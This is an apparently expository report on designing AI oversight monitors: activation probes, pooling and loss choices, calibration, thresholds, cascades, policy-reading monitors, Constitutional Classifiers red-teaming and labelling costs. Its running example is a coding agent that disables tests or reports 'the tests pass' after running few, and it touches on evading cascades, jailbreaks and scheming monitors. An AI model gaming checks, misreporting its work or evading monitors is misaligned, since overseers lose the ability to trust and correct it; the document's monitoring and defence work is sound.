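Prompt length explains the 82%. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a flag, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false flag and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Averaging scores over short windows helps because high-scoring harmless tokens rarely occur in groups. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

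The right pooling rule also depends on what the monitor is looking for. In McKenzie and colleagues' much shorter conversations, the mean, softmax and attention probes did best, probably because the stakes depended on the whole conversation. Similarly, no single reply stands out when the chatbot keeps a tired user talking for fifty minutes, so taking the maximum would help only if the model's activations late in the conversation reflected the accumulated pattern.

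### One label for thousands of tokens

Annotators usually label a whole transcript, but a monitor that has to stop an agent midway must score every token. Two transcripts might begin identically, with the agent then disabling the tests in one and fixing the program properly in the other. Applying ordinary cross-entropy to every token would push the score for their shared beginning towards 0.5, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

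Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by changing the loss. They first averaged the probe's output over 16 neighbouring tokens, giving a smoothed value *z*ₜ at each position *t*. They then weighted each position's cross-entropy by

*a*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions *s* in the transcript and τ is another temperature, which they set to 1. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the shared beginning a low score without penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless transcript gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

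### Calibration

A monitor is well calibrated if about 80% of the transcripts that score near 0.8 show the misbehaviour. The team can check this by sorting validation transcripts into bands by score and counting the real cases in each band.

The company's monitor will fail this check on ordinary traffic, because its training sample had a larger share of misleading transcripts than real traffic does, and training then gave them extra weight. The effect was the same as training on data in which half of all transcripts are misleading. At that base rate, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a transcript is misleading. If the base rate in real traffic is 0.01%, or odds of 1 to 9,999, the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.09%. The correction is rough because it assumes that each class looks the same in traffic as it did in training. When the team has labels from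 real traffic, it can instead replace σ(*z*) with σ(*αz* + *β*) and fit *α* and *β* to those labels.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were poorly calibrated on some of the test collections, especially social media posts about mental health. The probes mostly rated the stakes lower than GPT-4o did, which had supplied the labels.

Rescaling all the scores this way keeps them in the same order, so the monitor catches the same amount of misbehaviour at a given false-positive rate. Rescaling matters when a reviewer reads the score as a probability, or when a team combines the scores of two monitors.

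### A threshold that reviewers can live with

The company's agents produce 200,000 transcripts a day, and its reviewers can read 100 flags a day. At a base rate of 0.01%, about 20 transcripts a day are misleading. If the monitor catches all of them, reviewers can read 80 false flags, so the false-positive rate can be at most 80 ÷ 199,980, or about 0.04%.

The team sets the threshold at the score that only 0.04% of harmless transcripts exceed. The validation set is much too small for this, because 0.04% of its 855 harmless transcripts is less than one. With 100,000 harmless transcripts, about 40 would score above the threshold, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. The team can take these transcripts from unlabelled traffic, provided that people read the highest-scoring ones and remove any that are misleading. The team then measures recall, the share of misleading validation transcripts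 that score above the threshold. If recall is too low, the company needs a better monitor or more reviewers. The team uses the test set last, for a single measurement.

Anthropic set its thresholds in much the same way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose them so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One of the classifiers refused 0.038% of production traffic. The lower rate was better for users, but it could as easily have been higher than the target, so a team should measure the rate again on its own traffic.

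Another approach is to give each kind of mistake a weight. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on their validation data. The weight was 50 for flagging ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging harmless questions about security. When the team chose its probe and threshold with a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5, false flags on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of short attacks missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. Choosing the weights is a decision about acceptable risk, so it shouldn't be left to whoever writes the training code.

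### How much of the model to retrain

In a 2025 Anthropic study of monitors that take little compute to run, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes and fine-tuned classifiers with a compromise between the two. For the compromise, they copied the monitored model's last layer, or last few layers, and retrained only the copy. The copy starts from activations the model has already computed, and retraining it doesn't change the model's own answers.

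The team trained all the monitors on the same 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful part of the test had about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier defence. The team compared the monitors' detection at low false-positive rates. Anthropic kept its real computing costs confidential, so its cost figures for the retrained layer and for the probes that use the mean or moving average are illustrative.

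| Monitor | Extra compute, as a share of the monitored model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, exponential moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |
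| Full-size classifier | 100% | Slightly better than one retrained layer |

The "added question" asks the model whether the text is harmful, and the probe then reads the activations at the last token. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. For a company with enough compute to run one extra layer, retraining one layer looks like the best option in the table for the compute it uses. The probe with the moving average is a strong option when almost no extra compute is available.

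Classifiers with only some layers retrained had much higher validation loss, measured on prompts like those in training, than fully retrained classifiers that did equally well on the test. A team that chose between them by validation loss would have rejected good monitors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think that starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained classifiers handle unfamiliar prompts, which would not show up in validation on familiar ones.

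### Who made the labels, and what went wrong

Despite the title of this section, people labelled individual training examples in only one of the four studies.

| Study | Training examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | About 70,000 prompts written by Claude models | The written rules used to generate each prompt |
| McKenzie and colleagues | About 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
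| Kramár and colleagues | About 3,200 prompts and conversations | Cybersecurity experts for the short attacks; ordinary traffic counted as harmless |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | A quarter of a larger synthetic set of conversations | Scores from another classifier |

In the last case, the labels that came with the synthetic data worked about as well as the other classifier's scores. These studies are therefore good evidence about loss functions, pooling and thresholds, but weaker evidence about how human annotators' disagreements and mistakes affect a monitor.

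A monitor trained on a model's labels can learn that model's opinions. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes instead of a more general one. The researchers labelled samples of the test data themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% overall, but on only 75% of a collection with many culturally specific prompts. The human annotators agreed with one another on only 58% of that collection, so some of the disagreement with GPT-4o arose because the concept itself is unclear.

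All the monitors did worse on inputs unlike their training data. McKenzie and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes example scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The AUROC was over 0.99 on new synthetic examples but averaged 0.916 on the outside collections. In one case the probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but classified it as low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the collection used for testing improved the probe's results, and the synthetic data remained useful even with 256 of them.

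The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, which uses windows of ten tokens, missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26% of attacks spread over several turns. Only 41 of its training examples were multi-turn attacks. It also missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model working from a prompt, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten requests. On the combined measure of error, Flash scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%, at less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's cost. The error bars are too wide to rank the two on this measure, but the gap on rewritten requests is large.

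Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded conversations with attackers, and it missed about 1.4% of successful attacks. It nearly matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on the cases that the cheap monitor can't settle. The average cost per transcript is

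cost = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two monitors and *f* is the share of transcripts that reach the expensive one. If a probe costs 0.1% of the monitored model's computation, a full-size classifier costs 100% and 5% of traffic goes on to the classifier, the total is 5.1%. Since almost all traffic is harmless, *f* is nearly the same as the cheap monitor's false-positive rate.

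In the simplest version, every transcript that scores below the first threshold is treated as harmless and never reaches the expensive classifier. If the probe passes on 95% of misleading transcripts and the classifier flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of them. The first threshold therefore has to be low. Anyone who can reliably keep the probe's score below it doesn't have to evade the classifier.

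Kramár and colleagues instead used two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and leaves the rest for Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide. One of these cascades had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. For the setting with the lowest error, they report in one place that 8% of prompts went to Flash and in another that about 3% did, and the error bars again overlap.

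McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases whose scores were closest to the median to a more expensive monitor and averaged the two monitors' scores. This makes sense on test data that is half high-stakes, where the median falls among the doubtful cases. In real traffic the median transcript is plainly harmless, so the expensive monitor would receive harmless transcripts instead of doubtful ones. The researchers advise against using this method in deployment.

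A cascade can outperform its more compute-intensive monitor used alone because its two monitors make different mistakes. The probe may clear a harmless transcript that the classifier would have wrongly flagged. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Anthropic's production system therefore combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

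The team ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the original system. They measured 0.073% for the previous generation, so the recent improvement in refusals is much smaller than that comparison suggests.

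They also paid people to attack the cascade. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier. These counts are too small to show that the cascade is more robust, but there is no sign that using much less computation made it weaker.

### From misuse by users to misbehaviour by the model

Three of these studies built monitors for misuse, in which a user asks for dangerous help. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes situations, regardless of who was at fault. None of the four studies trained a monitor on transcripts of a model misbehaving on its own.

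The same methods work almost unchanged for monitoring an agent that misleads its user. A team can use the same loss, pooling rules and thresholds, because the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the user or the agent is at fault. The results on long prompts are especially relevant, since an agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens with the fault in only a few. The loss that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues designed for verdicts at every token is especially relevant too.

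These trained monitors and their error rates don't carry over to catching agents that misbehave. The Gemini probes and the monitors in the cheap-monitors study read only what the user wrote, so they would miss an agent that received an innocent request and then switched off the tests. The Constitutional Classifiers++ system also reads the model's reply, but it looks for dangerous information about weapons. High stakes are not a reliable stand-in for misbehaviour either. When McKenzie and colleagues compared their stakes labels with measures of deception by Llama-3.3-70B, deception rose with the stakes in some test datasets, showed no clear pattern in others, and fell in one. This doesn't settle whether a monitor trained on one kind of misbehaviour can recognise another, but a company that wants to catch misleading agents will probably need labelled examples of them.

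## Can a written policy replace human labels?

Labelled examples of misleading agents take a long time to collect, and the company already has a guide for labellers on what counts as misleading. The company could skip the training set and give the guide to a reasoning monitor as a written policy to apply to each transcript. This works only if the guide captures the judgements people would make and the monitor follows it.

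### When the rule changes

The company's first labelling guide didn't say whether a long summary is misleading if the agent mentions the disabled tests only near the end. Suppose the company now decides that it is. If its monitor is a fine-tuned classifier, annotators have to find every such summary among the 6,000 labelled transcripts and change its label. If there are only a handful, they need to collect more. The team then retrains the classifier, chooses a new threshold and tests the result. With a reasoning monitor, the team adds a sentence to the policy instead. It still has to rerun the tests, because a sentence about late disclosure could also change the verdict on an agent that put a trivial caveat last.

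OpenAI relies on this flexibility when it launches models. It can change the policies for Safety Reasoner, its internal reasoning monitor, faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. However, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some launches.

Pasting a new policy into a fine-tuned classifier's prompt doesn't replace human labels. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

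### What gpt-oss-safeguard can do

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard uses a written policy to classify user messages, model replies or whole chats, and developers can choose how much reasoning it does. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, and anyone can download and modify either one.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, the much larger GPT-5 Thinking, and the gpt-oss models they are based on.

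| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column are low because the test is strict. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human labels for all of them. If there were five policies and mistakes on each were independent, a score of 46.3% would require about 86% accuracy on each. ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot, is an easier test with one short policy, and the differences are small on it.

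Further training raised the larger model's score on the multi-policy test to about 14 percentage points above gpt-oss-120b's. If OpenAI trained the model on experts' judgements, as it did Safety Reasoner, much of that improvement comes from human labels, and a developer who writes a policy without collecting labels still benefits from labels OpenAI collected on other policies.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than the policy-reading model, but gives no figures. It suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. In its announcement, however, OpenAI recommends the policy-reading model for highly nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle badly. This gives a developer with a difficult rule and plenty of labels little help in choosing, so they would have to test both.

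The chain of thought makes it easier to find out why a verdict was wrong, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A reviewer should check any rule it quotes against the real policy.

All three tests concern content moderation, but *AdaGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its models read a numbered list of rules and the record of an agent's behaviour, then write an analysis and name the rules the agent broke. The rules go in the trusted part of the prompt and the record in a separate part marked as untrusted, a sensible precaution when the monitored model could write text addressed to the monitor. The 4-billion-parameter version was 89.3% accurate on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a good result on someone else's policies may not carry over to a team's own.

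### Does the monitor follow the text?

A monitor can be given a written policy and still judge by what it learned in training. *LPG* (2026) reports an experiment that checked for this. The researchers took examples that broke a policy and removed only the rule or rules that each example broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply policies, did so in only 36%. It had probably learned what violations usually look like, which is enough to do well on a test whose policies forbid those violations.

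These are small models, and larger ones may follow the text more closely. A team can easily run the check on its own monitor, and can also reverse a rule instead of deleting it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image monitors this way. It tests the same image under a policy that permits it and one that forbids it, and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. For the misleading agent, the team could run the monitor twice on each summary with a late disclosure, once under a policy that permits late disclosure and once under a policy that forbids it.

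Vague policies make the problem worse. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, points out that if a policy is ambiguous, a model can succeed in training by learning what generally seems objectionable. The model's developers refined their policies until labels were consistent, with an agreement score of at least 0.9. A rule such as "The agent should be honest with its user" would fail that standard, but one that specifies the false belief, the omission and the evidence the agent had would come much closer to meeting it.

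A more detailed policy also improves the models' verdicts. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only Bluesky's short descriptions of each kind of harmful post, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The same experiment compared giving models a written policy with giving them examples of posts that people had already judged. Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. People considered only 2.7% of the random posts harmful, or about 27 posts, which is too few to distinguish scores that close. Running the commercial models with examples took about three times as much time and money as running them with the policy. Majumdar and colleagues put the examples in the prompt rather than training on them, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's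 claim about trained classifiers.

### Training on examples generated from rules

Developers can also use the written policy to produce a training set. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* for the original version of Anthropic's defence against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. They were particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting method that gets a model to answer almost any question it should refuse.

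The team began with a "constitution", which here means two lists of topics. For chemical weapons, one list covers forbidden subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and the other covers permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products. Without the permitted list, the classifiers would tend to block anything that mentions chemistry.

A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote requests on all of these subjects, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. The team then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them in the ways that known jailbreaks do, and had a model invent further attacks. It also added ordinary harmless requests from contractors. Each example was labeled according to the subject it was written for, so nobody had to label the examples one by one.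 The team fine-tuned one classifier on this data to read what the user writes and another to read the reply as the model produces it. More training data improved detection, and more kinds of disguise generally did too.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack (or "red-team") a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports showed success on all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In the strongest reports, the attackers mostly exploited the automatic grading rather than weaknesses in the classifiers.

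The prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, though, which makes its resistance to attack much less impressive. For the next version, the team expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, the new classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Their successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, greatly reduced that added cost.

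The red-teamers attacked the prototype, so their 3,000 hours of work provide little evidence about the improved version. In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long public trial with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the trial. Four of them got through all eight, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The generated jailbreak attempts had not predicted which attacks people would find, which is a good reason to keep people in the testing even when they do none of the labelling.

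Sharma and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned classifiers with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with instructions alone, with a chain of thought and with 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of these versions, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and had no special training in applying policies, so a current reasoning monitor would probably narrow the gap. When the rule changes, a team using the fine-tuned classifiers edits the lists, generates new examples and retrains. That takes longer than editing a prompt but requires no new human labels.

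The main risk is that the generated examples are too similar. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors for scheming, in which an agent secretly works against the people it should serve. The researchers developed the monitors on synthetic transcripts based on written specifications. Elaborate methods for improving the monitor's prompt did no better than trying a set of prompts and keeping the best. One explanation they offer is that the elaborate methods tuned the prompt to quirks of the synthetic data.

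They then chose a prompt using 1,000 agent runs from ControlArena, a set of simulated environments for testing safeguards, and refined it by hand once. It scored 0.81 on a version of the AUROC that concentrates on part of the curve, about as well as the best monitors developed on synthetic data. Better-matched examples didn't help much, so the quirks of the synthetic data can't be the whole explanation.

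### Revising the policy against labels

A team can improve a policy with far fewer labels than it would need to train a classifier. Suppose the company has 500 labelled transcripts, with plenty of misleading agents among them. It uses 100 to revise the policy and holds out the other 400 for testing. The monitor disagrees with the annotators on 15 of the 100, and someone reads all 15:

| Cause of the disagreement | Transcripts | What to change |
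|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover late disclosure | 6 | Add a rule |
| The monitor treated an honest mistake as misleading | 4 | State that the agent must have had the correct information |
| The monitor overlooked a tool call in a long transcript | 3 | Nothing in the policy; change how the monitor reads long transcripts |
| The annotator was wrong | 2 | Correct the label |

Only ten of the disagreements are reasons to rewrite the policy. The wrong labels are unsurprising, since annotators' criteria can shift as they work. A team that treated every label as correct would write two bad rules to fit the wrong ones.

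The team then runs the old and new policies on the 400 held-out transcripts. Suppose the new policy corrects 18 of the old one's verdicts but gets 6 wrong that the old one got right, which raises accuracy by 3 percentage points. The other 376 transcripts, on which both policies were right or both were wrong, don't affect the comparison. If the revision had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

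A policy can overfit the transcripts used to revise it, much as a classifier can. For example, if two of the late disclosures happen to appear in the final paragraph of a summary, someone might write a rule against disclosures in final paragraphs. The rule would give the right verdict on both transcripts but wrongly flag a disclosure in any one-paragraph summary. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* shows a milder form of this. In the 2026 study, a model revised guidelines for finding disease names in text, using ten documents with known answers. After four rounds, the labelling model had recovered many of the mentions the revisions targeted, but it was also making new errors.

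Trying many versions of a policy causes overfitting even if each rule is reasonable. Suppose 20 versions would each agree with people on 80% of transcripts in the long run. On a revision set of 50, chance typically moves each score up or down by about 6 percentage points. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the highest score would average about 90%, even though the version that got it was no better than the rest. Versions of one policy share most of their mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The held-out transcripts protect against this only while nobody uses them to make changes. Once someone edits the policy to fix the six spoiled verdicts, the team needs new transcripts for the next test.

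### A measured gain from 120 cases

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measured how much a revision of this kind is worth. Two education experts had spent six months sorting what tutors say in mathematics lessons into 30 categories, and improving the written instructions as they went. The researchers took the first version of those instructions and had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 statements that the experts had never seen. They looked for statements that divided the models, using

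*D* = −Σ *p*₍c₎ log₂ *p*₍c₎ ÷ log₂ *n*

where *p*₍c₎ is the share of the models that chose category *c* and *n* is the number of models. *D* is 0 when all six agree, about 0.39 when they split evenly between two categories, and 1 when each chooses a different one.

Each expert then labelled 60 of the disputed statements and explained every choice, without seeing the models' choices. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the 120 labels and explanations to rewrite the instructions. The researchers also tried having the experts edit a revision drafted by the model, or answer questions it generated about unclear rules, and scored every version of the instructions on 4,032 held-out labels.

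| Instructions | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revision | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained 120 cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

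The table gives more than one accuracy where the researchers tried different ways of turning the experts' work into instructions. The model's own revision didn't help because disagreement shows where a boundary is unclear, but not where people want it to be. The labels and explanations supplied that information, and they helped most in the ten categories where the models disagreed most. F1 in those categories rose from 0.295 to 0.568.

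The three hours are not really a substitute for the six months, because the experts did this work after finishing the original project and already had settled views on the difficult cases. The labelling exercise was also the last of the three they tried, and they had produced the labels used for testing. A team new to its subject would probably gain less. He and colleagues studied a single project, and tutoring is very different from misbehaviour by agents. Still, a gain of 11.5 percentage points from 120 cases is large, and the comparison with the model's unaided revision suggests that the gain came from the experts.

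Revising a prompt without any labels is unreliable. He et al. cite earlier work in which 20 people repeatedly revised a data-labelling prompt with no correct answers to check it against, and only nine ended up with a more accurate prompt.

### When labels are still worth collecting for training

Some developers now use human labels mainly for testing. *PAM* (2025) trains moderation filters on data generated from written policies and reserves human judgements for evaluation. The filters matched the annotators' average judgement more closely than individual language models did. The scheming monitors and Anthropic's classifiers are further evidence that a useful monitor can start from written text.

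A written policy suits misbehaviour that is rare, new or easy to define. The company's agents mislead a user about 20 times a day in 200,000 transcripts. Even if annotators could find every case, they would need 500 days to collect 10,000 of them, and by then the company would have replaced the agent. The definition fits on a page and the evidence is in the transcript, so a written policy is the better starting point. Annotators can then review a few hundred borderline transcripts to test and revise the policy.

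Labels still improve accuracy when the rule is stable, examples are plentiful and people can recognise the behaviour more easily than they can describe it. The chatbot that keeps a tired user talking may be an example. Annotators might agree on which conversations the chatbot prolonged, yet struggle to write a rule that separates them from conversations the user wanted to continue. If the company has thousands of such conversations, a classifier could learn distinctions that nobody managed to write into the policy. OpenAI's statement about dedicated classifiers suggests that labels help in such cases, but without published figures it is hard to know how much.

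Labels are also valuable when the company wants to know how much people would disagree, for example to flag any transcript that 40% of users would object to. A policy only sets out the company's own view. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared large language models with much smaller models fine-tuned on many people's labels. The small models predicted disagreement better on most of the datasets, including every dataset about emotions, but the large models did better on two others without using any labels.

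## What does human labelling cost, and what reduces the cost?

Asking ten people about every transcript takes ten times as much reading as asking one. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all of that reading is of harmless transcripts. The cost of each misbehaving example found is therefore a better guide to a project's budget than the price of a single label, and it can be thousands of times higher.

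### The cost of one label

Labelling a transcript costs reading time, the time to settle disagreements, and a share of the fixed costs:

cost per transcript = *k* × *t* × *w* + *d* × *a* + *F* ÷ *N*

Here *k* annotators each spend *t* hours on each transcript and cost *w* an hour. They disagree on a share *d* of transcripts, and each disagreement costs *a* to settle (adjudication). *F* is the total cost of writing the guide and training the annotators, which is spread over *N* transcripts.

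In an invented example, an annotator who costs $30 an hour and takes 3 minutes per transcript costs $1.50 per label. Having three annotators label each transcript costs $4.50. If they disagree on 10% of transcripts, and a senior colleague at $80 an hour takes 15 minutes to resolve each dispute, adjudication adds an average of $2 per transcript. Training ten annotators for two days costs $4,800, or $1.20 per transcript if they label 4,000. The total is $7.70 per transcript, about five times the cost of a single label.

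Reading time probably varies the most between projects. A labeller can read about 750 words in three minutes. An agent transcript of 10,000 tokens is perhaps 7,500 words, which takes half an hour to read, and its chain of thought may also be hard to follow. Contractors in the CriticGPT study took about 50 minutes per example.

A team can save money on second readings by focusing them on labels that are likely to be wrong. Markov and colleagues found that random audits of their annotators' work were inefficient, because almost all the texts were harmless and correctly labelled. Instead, they audited 10 texts in each category that annotators had marked as undesired and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%. They also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors checked some of the texts where a model contradicted the label.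 If more than 30% of the checked labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the texts where the model and the label disagreed.

### The cost of one misbehaving example

If annotators recognise every case they read, the cost of finding one is

cost per example found = cost per label ÷ share of the sample that shows the misbehaviour

The company whose coding agents mislead the user in about one of every 10,000 transcripts might want 200 examples of this for training. The table compares labelling a random sample with labelling a sample chosen by a filter, in which 5% of the transcripts are misleading. Each label takes 3 minutes and costs $1.50.

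| | Random sample | Filtered sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is misleading | 0.01% | 5% |
| Labels needed for 200 examples | 2,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Annotators' time | 100,000 hours | 200 hours |
| Total cost | $3,000,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost per example found | $15,000 | $30 |

One person would need about 55 working years to label the random sample. The filter reduces that to five weeks. No plausible saving from lower pay or faster reading comes close, so most ways of cutting labelling costs involve choosing what people read.

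The filter has a cost too. If it picks out half of the misleading transcripts, it has to read 4,000,000 to find 200, which is 20 days of the company's traffic. Its cost per example is

filter's cost per transcript ÷ (base rate × filter's recall)

This comes to $20 at a tenth of a cent per transcript and $200 at one cent, which is far more than the annotators' time costs. The filter that runs on all the traffic should therefore be very cheap, such as an activation probe or a keyword search.

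A more serious problem is that a filter finds only the kinds of misbehaviour it responds to. A search for edits to test files will find agents that switched off failing tests, but not an agent that ran three tests out of forty and reported that "the tests pass". The company could collect its 200 examples without including any of the second kind. A monitor trained on them might miss every such agent and still score well on a test set collected with the same filter. Adding random transcripts won't fix this, since 400 of them would contain on average only 0.04 misleading ones.

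Several filters that check different evidence should help. One could check tool calls, another the agent's final summary, and a third complaints from users. Some faults also require a filter that checks two things together. For example, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), at Google, worked on adverts that are offensive only beside a particular search query. A filter that checked only the advert or only the query would miss them. The team lists the rarity of such cases and the high cost of human labelling among its main difficulties.

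### Active learning

A fixed filter is no better after 4,000 labels than it was at the start. Active learning improves on this by using the unfinished monitor as the filter and retraining it as labels arrive:

1. Annotators label a small starting set.
2. The team trains a first version of the monitor on it.
3. The monitor scores a large pool of unlabelled transcripts.
4. The team picks a batch that should teach the monitor the most.
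5. Annotators label the batch, the team adds it to the training set, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The team stops when a separate validation set shows little further improvement.

The usual choice in step 4 is uncertainty sampling, which takes the transcripts that score closest to 0.5. In a simplified version of the bedtime example, a conversation counts as a violation if the chatbot keeps the user talking past an unknown cut-off between 0 and 60 minutes. An annotator first judges a 30-minute conversation. If it is acceptable, the next one lasts 45 minutes, and so on. Each label halves the remaining range, so ten labels narrow the cut-off to within four seconds, while ten conversations picked at random would leave a gap of several minutes. According to MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of teaching notes, error can in theory shrink in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ with *n* chosen labels,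 compared with 1/*n* for random ones.

The saving is much smaller for real monitors, because they have thousands or billions of parameters instead of one cut-off and need examples far from the boundary too. Annotators are also likely to disagree on the transcripts nearest the boundary, so each takes longer to read and more often needs adjudication. Active learning therefore reduces the number of labels but raises *t* and *d* in the cost formula.

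Uncertainty sampling can also pick many similar transcripts. If an agent attempted one repair twenty times, all twenty transcripts might score near 0.5, and labelling them all would improve the monitor little more than labelling one. Diversity sampling avoids this, for example by grouping similar transcripts and taking a few from each group. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes a Google Research algorithm that selects data for both diversity and usefulness, with a mathematical guarantee on the result. Markov's team used a simpler correction. They grouped texts by information attached to each one and weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another would get only 10 times the weight.

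How often to retrain depends on the size of the monitor. Retraining a large model after every label would take far too much computation, which is why the MIT notes recommend choosing examples in batches. A very small classifier can retrain each time. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes one that sorted prompts into categories of attack. People had written the prompts to try to get past a language model's defences. The classifier was a logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe, and its inputs were embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. Scoring all of the more than 270,000 prompts at every step would have been impractical, so the researchers drew a sample of about 18,000. After each label, the tool retrained and showed them the prompt nearest the classifier's boundary to label next. They needed only 100 to 200 labels per category. Once they had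 labelled enough, the tool mostly showed them edge cases, such as prompts that mixed English with another language when the category was "non-English input".

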